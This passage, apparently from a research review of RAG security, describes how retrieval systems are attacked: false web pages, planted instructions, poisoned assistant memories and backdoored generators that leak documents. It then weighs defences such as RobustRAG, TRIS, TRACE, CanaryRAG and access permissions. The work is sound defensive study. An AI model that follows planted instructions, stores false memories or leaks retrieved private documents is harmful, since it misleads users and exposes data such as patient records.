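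Most of the reports also come from companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Aim and PromptArmor promote their products in the same posts that describe the flaws. Ravia, for example, writes that EchoLeak completely compromised the integrity of Copilot's data, although the attack copied data without altering it. The vendors of the affected systems have a reason to play down the danger, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind their statements that no customer suffered harm.

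### Web pages that change answers

Anyone can add to the knowledge base of an assistant that searches the web. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested this by publishing an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot dog eating skill, with himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. The page was on a personal website with few visitors and contained no hidden instructions or optimised text.

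The contest never took place, so the answers can only have come from his page or copies of it. But the subject made the test easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for the subject, so a new page about it has little competition.

A second journalist's failure supports this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI tool she tested still named Germain. He suspects that his claim was harder to displace because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it. The BBC article said the claim was false but may still have reinforced it, because a search system can match a page to a question without detecting that the page contradicts the claim.

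Germain also invented a group of traffic police officers famous for their hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them during the conversation, and Google's AI summary described two of them as real. This was a single search, but someone other than Germain ran it, on a different false claim.

He says that companies use the same method to promote medical and financial products. He also mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product in a category and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first. He does not name the study, and a list in which a company ranks itself first is not always false or written to deceive an AI system. A propaganda site could also use the method, most easily for an event it had invented, because no accurate report of that event would exist.

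Google later changed its spam policies to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced.

### How common planted instructions are

Web surveys show prevalence better than individual cases do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for instructions aimed at AI systems. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

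Two further sources, searched specifically for such phrases, brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the instructions' apparent purposes. Some instructions have more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Websites (hosts) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
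| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Website owners use many of these instructions to keep out programs that collect their content, which is not poisoning in any ordinary sense. Promotional instructions are closer to the attacks in this field, but fewer people are involved than the number of instructions suggests. For example, all 542 demands to cite a page as a source come from two websites.

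Strangers rarely planted instructions on other people's websites. In the Common Crawl data, 81% of the instructions were in the site operator's own content and only 2% were in user contributions such as comments. Much of the rest was in material that platforms publish for others, such as job advertisements.

About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information a server sends with a page. A RAG system would normally discard these headers when it extracts a page's text for its index, which means many of the instructions would never reach a generator.

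Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions. They gave 13 models 100 pages, each containing a different instruction, and asked for a summary. When the models received plain text, they followed the instruction in 3.9% of attempts, and the smallest models did so in 8%. With the page's full code, the rate was 1.1%, partly because some models could not process such long inputs and gave no usable answer.

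These rates are far below the 80% to 90% or more that many laboratory attacks achieve, but the two are not directly comparable. Most of the instructions were crude, and nobody had tuned them to a particular question or model. If extracting the plain text also removed instructions from headers and comments, the rate among the instructions that reached a model would be higher than 3.9%. The researchers also gave each page directly to the model, so they did not test whether a retriever would have selected it.

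Google searched the same archive, Common Crawl, and also found few attempts to steal data, most of them unsophisticated. It found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gives no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Both surveys could have missed the same attacks, because Common Crawl omits most social media and anything behind a login, and a website can show AI agents a different page from the one it shows the archive's crawler.

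Both surveys searched for phrases used to give instructions, so they would miss a page that simply states a falsehood, like Germain's ranking or Zou and colleagues' poisoned documents. The share of web pages written to mislead AI search in this way therefore remains unknown.

### False memories

Many assistants save facts and preferences from earlier conversations and add some of them to later prompts. A false entry in this memory works much like a poisoned document, but the memory is small, so there are few other entries to compete with it for retrieval, and the assistant treats it as the user's own wishes. A false entry usually affects only one person, and a hospital that vetted every document in its shared knowledge base would not find one in a nurse's personal memory.

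The clearest evidence of real use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to place promotional entries in assistants' memories. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The request appears to the assistant to come from the user.

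All 31 were real businesses. Several offered health or financial advice, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that their makers advertise as a way to get websites cited in AI answers. Companies can use these tools without knowing anything about embeddings or language models.

Microsoft documents attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the entry or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency, are invented. Microsoft calls the technique widespread, but it does not give the total number of links it examined, so a rate cannot be calculated from the 31 companies it found.

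An attacker may not need the user to click anything. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, reports on MEMGHOST, an attack that plants false memories through a single e-mail. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false information in 49% of cases. The attack changes an answer, however, only if the assistant also retrieves the entry at the right moment and relies on it.

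TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security firm Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a fact and uses it weeks later in an unrelated task. By then, the user may have forgotten the page, and deleting the page would not remove the stored fact.

Attackers can also exploit other personal records that an assistant retrieves. The security firm Tenable found that a malicious web page could add entries to a visitor's Google search history. When Gemini later read the history to personalise an answer, it followed instructions in those entries and could leak the user's location and saved information to an outside website. Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model.

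### Backdoored generators

None of these reports describes a backdoored generator leaking a knowledge base, but the investigations behind them would not have found one. A generator's backdoor is in the model's parameters, whereas the product flaws all involved planted text and the surveys examined web pages.

An operator would also struggle to notice such a leak. The backdoor has no effect until someone uses the trigger. The system then returns the documents as an answer to a user's question, so the attacker doesn't need a suspicious link or an unexpected e-mail to extract them. In the logs, the leak would look like a long answer that quotes its sources, as many legitimate answers do.

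A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that N organisations unknowingly run backdoored generators and that each has an independent chance d of discovering the backdoor and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports one is

(1 − d)ᴺ

If each backdoored system independently has a 1% chance of being reported, there is about a 61% chance that none of 50 such systems would be reported, so the lack of reports would barely count against their existence. For 500 systems, the chance falls to 0.7%, and the lack of reports becomes strong evidence against their existence. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, however, and if it is 0.1%, the chance that none of 500 systems would be reported is again about 61%.

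A better reason to think such backdoors are rare is that attackers have had easier options. To use one, an attacker must get an organisation with valuable documents to adopt a poisoned model or dataset, and then gain access to the finished system. EchoLeak required only one employee's e-mail address.

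## Tests of defences

An operator can try to keep poisoned documents out of the knowledge base, remove them after retrieval, limit their influence on the answer or block suspicious answers. Rerankers and extra documents with the correct answer weaken many attacks as a side effect, but most of the defences in this section target the attacks directly. A defence that achieves a low attack success rate may still not be worth using if it discards genuine documents, blocks legitimate answers or needs dozens of extra calls to the language model.

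### Simple filters

PoisonedRAG tested three inexpensive defences against its own attack. One was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Nonsense has high perplexity, but GPT-4 wrote the false passages, and the copied question before each one was ordinary English. The filter caught most of the poisoned documents only at settings that also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. Documents with text optimised for the retriever were only slightly easier to detect.

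Removing exact duplicates from the knowledge base had no effect on the attack's success rate, because GPT-4 had written each passage separately.

Rewording the user's question before the search required an extra model call and lowered the attack's success rate a little, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, poisoned documents still took all five places in the results.

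### Separate answers and a vote

RobustRAG, a method from 2024, limits how much any one document can affect the answer. The generator answers the question from each retrieved document separately, so a poisoned document cannot change the answers from the others. The system then combines the separate answers, for example by keeping only keywords that appear in enough of them.

Suppose the hospital's assistant retrieves ten documents about the blood thinner and takes a simple vote among their answers. Without an attack, eight give the correct interval before surgery and two give no answer. One poisoned document displaces at worst one of the eight, so the correct interval still wins by seven votes to one. Six poisoned documents can displace six of the eight, in which case the false interval wins by six votes to two.

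In general, let v₁ be the number of documents that support the leading answer without an attack, and v₂ the number that support the runner-up. Then m poisoned documents cannot change the result if

v₁ − m > v₂ + m

In the example, 8 − m must be greater than m, so the correct answer is safe from up to three poisoned documents.

RobustRAG's certificate proves that the answer to a particular question will stay correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as no more than a stated number of the retrieved documents are poisoned. The guarantee therefore holds even against attackers who know exactly how the defence works. Because the limit applies to retrieved documents, the proof does not need the unrealistic assumption, used in Cheng, Sun and colleagues' theorem, that retrieval resembles a random draw.

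RobustRAG's guarantee covers only some questions. Xu and colleagues report in their survey of RAG security that its certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on a set of multiple-choice questions and 31% to 38% on an open-ended version. The guarantee also requires genuine documents to outnumber poisoned ones by a large enough margin. On Natural Questions, often only one of the top five retrieved documents contains the correct answer, so a single poisoned document could produce a tie in a simple vote.

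Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG. Their system retrieved 50 documents, only five of them planted. The attack's success rate fell from 67% to 2% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 1% on HotpotQA. However, the system answered only 5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. A model that reads each passage alone cannot easily combine facts from several of them.

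The 5% figure is doubtful, though. When the researchers repeated the test with the same setting on 30 questions, the system answered 53% correctly, and they could not explain the difference. With a better setting, it answered 67% correctly and the attack success rate was 3%. The system needs 31 to 36 model calls per question, compared with one for an ordinary system.

### Three checks on the retrieved documents

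TRIS, Bin Munir and colleagues' own defence, needs far fewer calls in its default form. It first embeds the retrieved documents again with a different embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. It then removes any document whose opening words closely match the question. An optional third step has a language model answer the question from its own knowledge, then removes documents that strongly contradict this answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

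The clustering and word-matching checks alone, which add about 12 milliseconds per question, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 3% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA and 4% on MS-MARCO. The share of correct answers on Natural Questions rose from 33% under attack to 74%, close to the 76% without an attack. On HotpotQA it recovered less, to 58% compared with 74%.

Word matching alone cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the question. Bin Munir and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knows that the system uses TRIS but not its settings. Reworded documents succeeded for 45% of Natural Questions queries with no defence, 32% with the two quick checks and 15% with the language-model check as well. That check added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

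When the attacker had the retriever's parameters, the best configuration reduced the attack's success rate from about 74% to 28%. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knew which second embedding model TRIS uses or what its thresholds are.

The language-model check can help only where the model's training data covered the subject. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained and left every document in place, as its designers intended. It would probably also abstain on questions about a hospital's private protocols. Its exception for genuine updates could also let through the documents of CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, which present a false answer as a recent correction. Bin Munir and colleagues tested only variants of PoisonedRAG.

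TRIS failed when the system retrieved only five documents, and 85% to 93% of attacks succeeded. The researchers blame the difficulty of forming clusters from so few documents. Another likely cause is that all five may have been poisoned, because TRIS passes on the unfiltered documents if its checks would remove them all. An operator whose system retrieves five documents would have to retrieve more before filtering.

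Xu and colleagues found few defence studies that include even a limited test against an informed attacker, and they single out RobustRAG and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources. They also found that 31 of 64 attack papers describe attacks on questions the attacker does not know in advance or on records the attacker has yet to discover, but only two of 56 defence papers describe protection against such attacks. A defence that works well against PoisonedRAG, which targets known questions, may therefore not work as well against a document that responds to a trigger.

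### Detection from the generator's internal activity

An operator who can read the generator's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can look for signs of poisoning in them. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded these activations at the last token of the prompt and trained a small neural network to distinguish those that precede a correct answer from those that precede an attacker's answer.

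In tests with five generators of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and the three usual benchmarks, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved documents was poisoned, and it took about two milliseconds per answer. But an operator who uses a model only through a provider's API cannot see its activations, so the provider would have to run the detector.

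The comparison also leaves out answers that are wrong for ordinary reasons. Tan and colleagues trained the detector on correct answers and successful attacks, so it might also flag many ordinary mistakes. Those flags could be useful but would not show that anyone had poisoned the system. The three attacks tested all predate the detector, so the tests did not measure how well it would resist documents written to evade it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code could lead to such attacks.

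*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* describes a detector called TRACE, which needs no training. TRACE uses gradients to find the words in each retrieved document that most strongly push the generator towards an answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several documents and pass a second check. Those words often reveal the false answer the attacker wanted. In most tests TRACE took about one second per question, though with one generator it took nine.

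At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms for 13% of clean questions. Other settings raised detection above 90% with almost every generator or brought false alarms below 10%, but not both. TRACE can mistake agreement among genuine documents for an attack. When at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%, although this test used only 17 questions. An operator who adds correct documents to protect a subject could therefore make TRACE less useful on that subject. The researchers have not validated TRACE against attacks that plant a single document, such as CorruptRAG.

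False alarms can far outnumber true ones even when the false-alarm rate is low, because most answers in a real system are not poisoned. If 10 of 10,000 answers were poisoned, a detector that catches 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. TRACE's balanced setting would raise about 9 true alarms and 1,300 false ones. The researchers therefore recommend using TRACE to select cases to investigate, not to block answers automatically.

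### Provenance and control over what enters

Controlling the collection would stop poisoned documents earlier, but researchers have studied this much less. In Xu and colleagues' survey, most of the attack papers start at the knowledge base, but only four of the defence papers do. D-RAG keeps decentralised records of where documents came from and controls access to them. *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptography to link an answer to its sources. The other two papers describe ways to trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it, so that the operator can remove them.

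The tests of TRACE also included RAGForensics, one of these tracing methods, which detected 85% to 99% of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. In normal use, however, RAGForensics can start only after someone notices that an answer is wrong, and by then a user, such as a nurse, may have acted on it.

A provenance record shows where a document came from, but not whether it is true. A false passage from an insider would carry the hospital's label. Even so, the record lets an operator rank internal guidelines above public web pages and remove every document that came from a source later found to be malicious. Its value depends on how strictly the operator screens sources before admitting them.

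### Instructions and filters against leaks

Defences against a generator that leaks its documents face a different problem, because those documents are genuine. Peng and colleagues tested two defences on a backdoored Gemma 2B with questions from MedMCQA. They first added an instruction not to repeat anything from the retrieved context. Verbatim extraction fell only from 97.0% to 94.6%, a difference of 12 out of 500 questions, and paraphrased extraction fell from 65.4% to 63.2%. Qi, Zhang and colleagues had also found that an instruction barely affected the unpoisoned Llama 3 model.

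Peng and colleagues then blocked any output whose named entities overlapped with a retrieved document's by more than 95%. Verbatim extraction fell to 0.0%, but the filter guaranteed this result because the study also defines verbatim extraction as an overlap above 95%.

If a discharge letter has 40 named entities and the model copies the letter but omits three of them, the overlap is 37/40, or 92.5%. The copy passes the filter, and the study counts the attack as a failure, although nearly the whole letter has leaked. A more informative test would have measured how much private text remained in the outputs that passed.

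The result for paraphrases is more useful because a paraphrase needs an overlap of only 61% to count as a success. The filter reduced the success rate from 65.4% to 43.0%, which implies that about a third of the successful paraphrases had kept more than 95% of the entities. A lower threshold would catch more paraphrases, but it could also block legitimate answers, such as the exact wording of a guideline a nurse asked for. Peng and colleagues did not report how many ordinary answers their filter would block.

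Chen and colleagues tested three detectors against Peng and colleagues' backdoors and an ordinary extraction request. The simplest one blocks an answer if its ROUGE-L overlap with the retrieved documents exceeds 0.5. Another, SelfDefend, uses a second language model to check the question for malicious intent.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the third detector, CanaryRAG, which is modelled on a protection against memory attacks in ordinary software. It inserts random strings, called canaries, into the retrieved documents. These should appear in the output only if the model copies a document, so the system checks the output as the model writes it and stops if a canary appears.

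An attacker who knows about the canaries could tell the model to leave them out. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second request in parallel that requires the model to produce them, and treats their absence from that response as a sign of an attack. Xie and colleagues report that this works even against attackers who know about it, with a negligible effect on speed, although the model must run twice for each question.

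The table gives the range of attack success rates that Chen and colleagues found across three generators and three kinds of data.

| Defence | Ordinary extraction request | Verbatim backdoor | Paraphrasing backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3–67% | 63–100% | 10–77% |
| Similarity above 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SelfDefend | 0–11% | 63–97% | 10–74% |
| CanaryRAG | 0–9% | 0–12% | 0–23% |

The extraction rates of zero for similarity detection have the same flaw as Peng and colleagues' zero, because Chen and colleagues also define a successful extraction as a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. The filter would rarely block ordinary answers about patient conversations or e-mails, but it would block the 40% or more of ordinary code answers that resemble the retrieved functions, which would make a coding assistant almost unusable.

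SelfDefend, which examines only the question, stopped most ordinary extraction requests but had little effect on the backdoors, whose triggers need no suspicious instruction.

CanaryRAG's results are the most informative of the three because whether a canary is present does not depend on the ROUGE-L threshold. It stopped most verbatim copying, including by generators with backdoors it was not built to detect. However, Chen and colleagues measured only attack success, not how many ordinary answers each detector would block. Their 2026 attack also kept most of its success against all three detectors.

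### Further training and model vetting

Chen and colleagues tested whether an operator who adopts a published model can erase their backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. On patient conversations, the attack still succeeded for 89% to 100% of questions after fine-tuning, and no model's rate fell by more than 2 percentage points. On e-mails and code, success rates after fine-tuning were between 54% and 86%.

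The drop was small in most settings, but with the Qwen model on code, the average overlap between the recovered text and the original fell from 0.87 to 0.60. The backdoor probably persists because the clean examples lack the trigger, which is also why extra clean data does little to dilute poison. This backdoor came from a training set with 40% poison. One planted with the 3% to 5% that Peng and colleagues used might be easier to erase, but this experiment does not test that.

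Clean fine-tuning is a weak test of whether an operator can repair a model, because it does not target the backdoor. Chen and colleagues list dedicated removal methods among the defences they did not evaluate. Vetting a model before use is also difficult, because the operator does not know which trigger to try. Peng and colleagues' backdoored Gemma leaked more even without the trigger, which could reveal the backdoor, but a more selective backdoor might not cause this rise.

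### Protection against one route does not cover the others

A hospital could check every document in its knowledge base, and a backdoored generator could still leak its discharge letters. Peng and colleagues' attack worked on a clean collection, so removing false documents would not have stopped it. Vetting the generator does not protect against planted false documents either, since PoisonedRAG succeeded against ordinary models with no backdoor.

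Tan and colleagues tested Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method for detecting backdoors in language models, on answers affected by poisoned documents. On HotpotQA, it flagged 19% of the poisoned answers and 25% of the correct ones. The method is designed to detect a shortcut from a trigger to an output, but a model misled by a document may be reasoning normally from false evidence.

A backdoored retriever can get past both kinds of check, since it can do harm with genuine documents and a clean generator.

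Limiting what each user can retrieve reduces the possible damage from both planted documents and backdoored generators. Let D(u) be the set of documents that user u may open. If the system searches only those documents, then however many questions the user asks,

documents leaked through u's account ≤ |D(u)|

Access permissions limit how much an attack can leak. If a nurse has access to 300 of a hospital's 60,000 discharge letters, the nurse's queries can leak at most those 300, or 0.5%. This limit applies whether the leak starts with a trigger in the nurse's question or an instruction in a planted document, even if nobody detects the attack. The search component has to enforce the permissions before any text reaches the generator, because a backdoored or manipulated generator could fail to follow a rule in its prompt.

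Such limits can also keep planted documents away from their targets. In the Slack AI case, a search restricted to the user's own channels would not have retrieved the attacker's message. The defences in Xu and colleagues' survey include AC-RAG, which applies detailed permissions to retrieved knowledge, and Retrieval Pivot, which checks permissions at each step through a network of linked documents.

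The limit applies to each account separately, so if a planted instruction reaches many nurses, the attacker may collect letters from all of their accounts. Permissions also do not prevent a false answer when the poisoned document is in a collection that everyone may search, such as the hospital's treatment guidelines.
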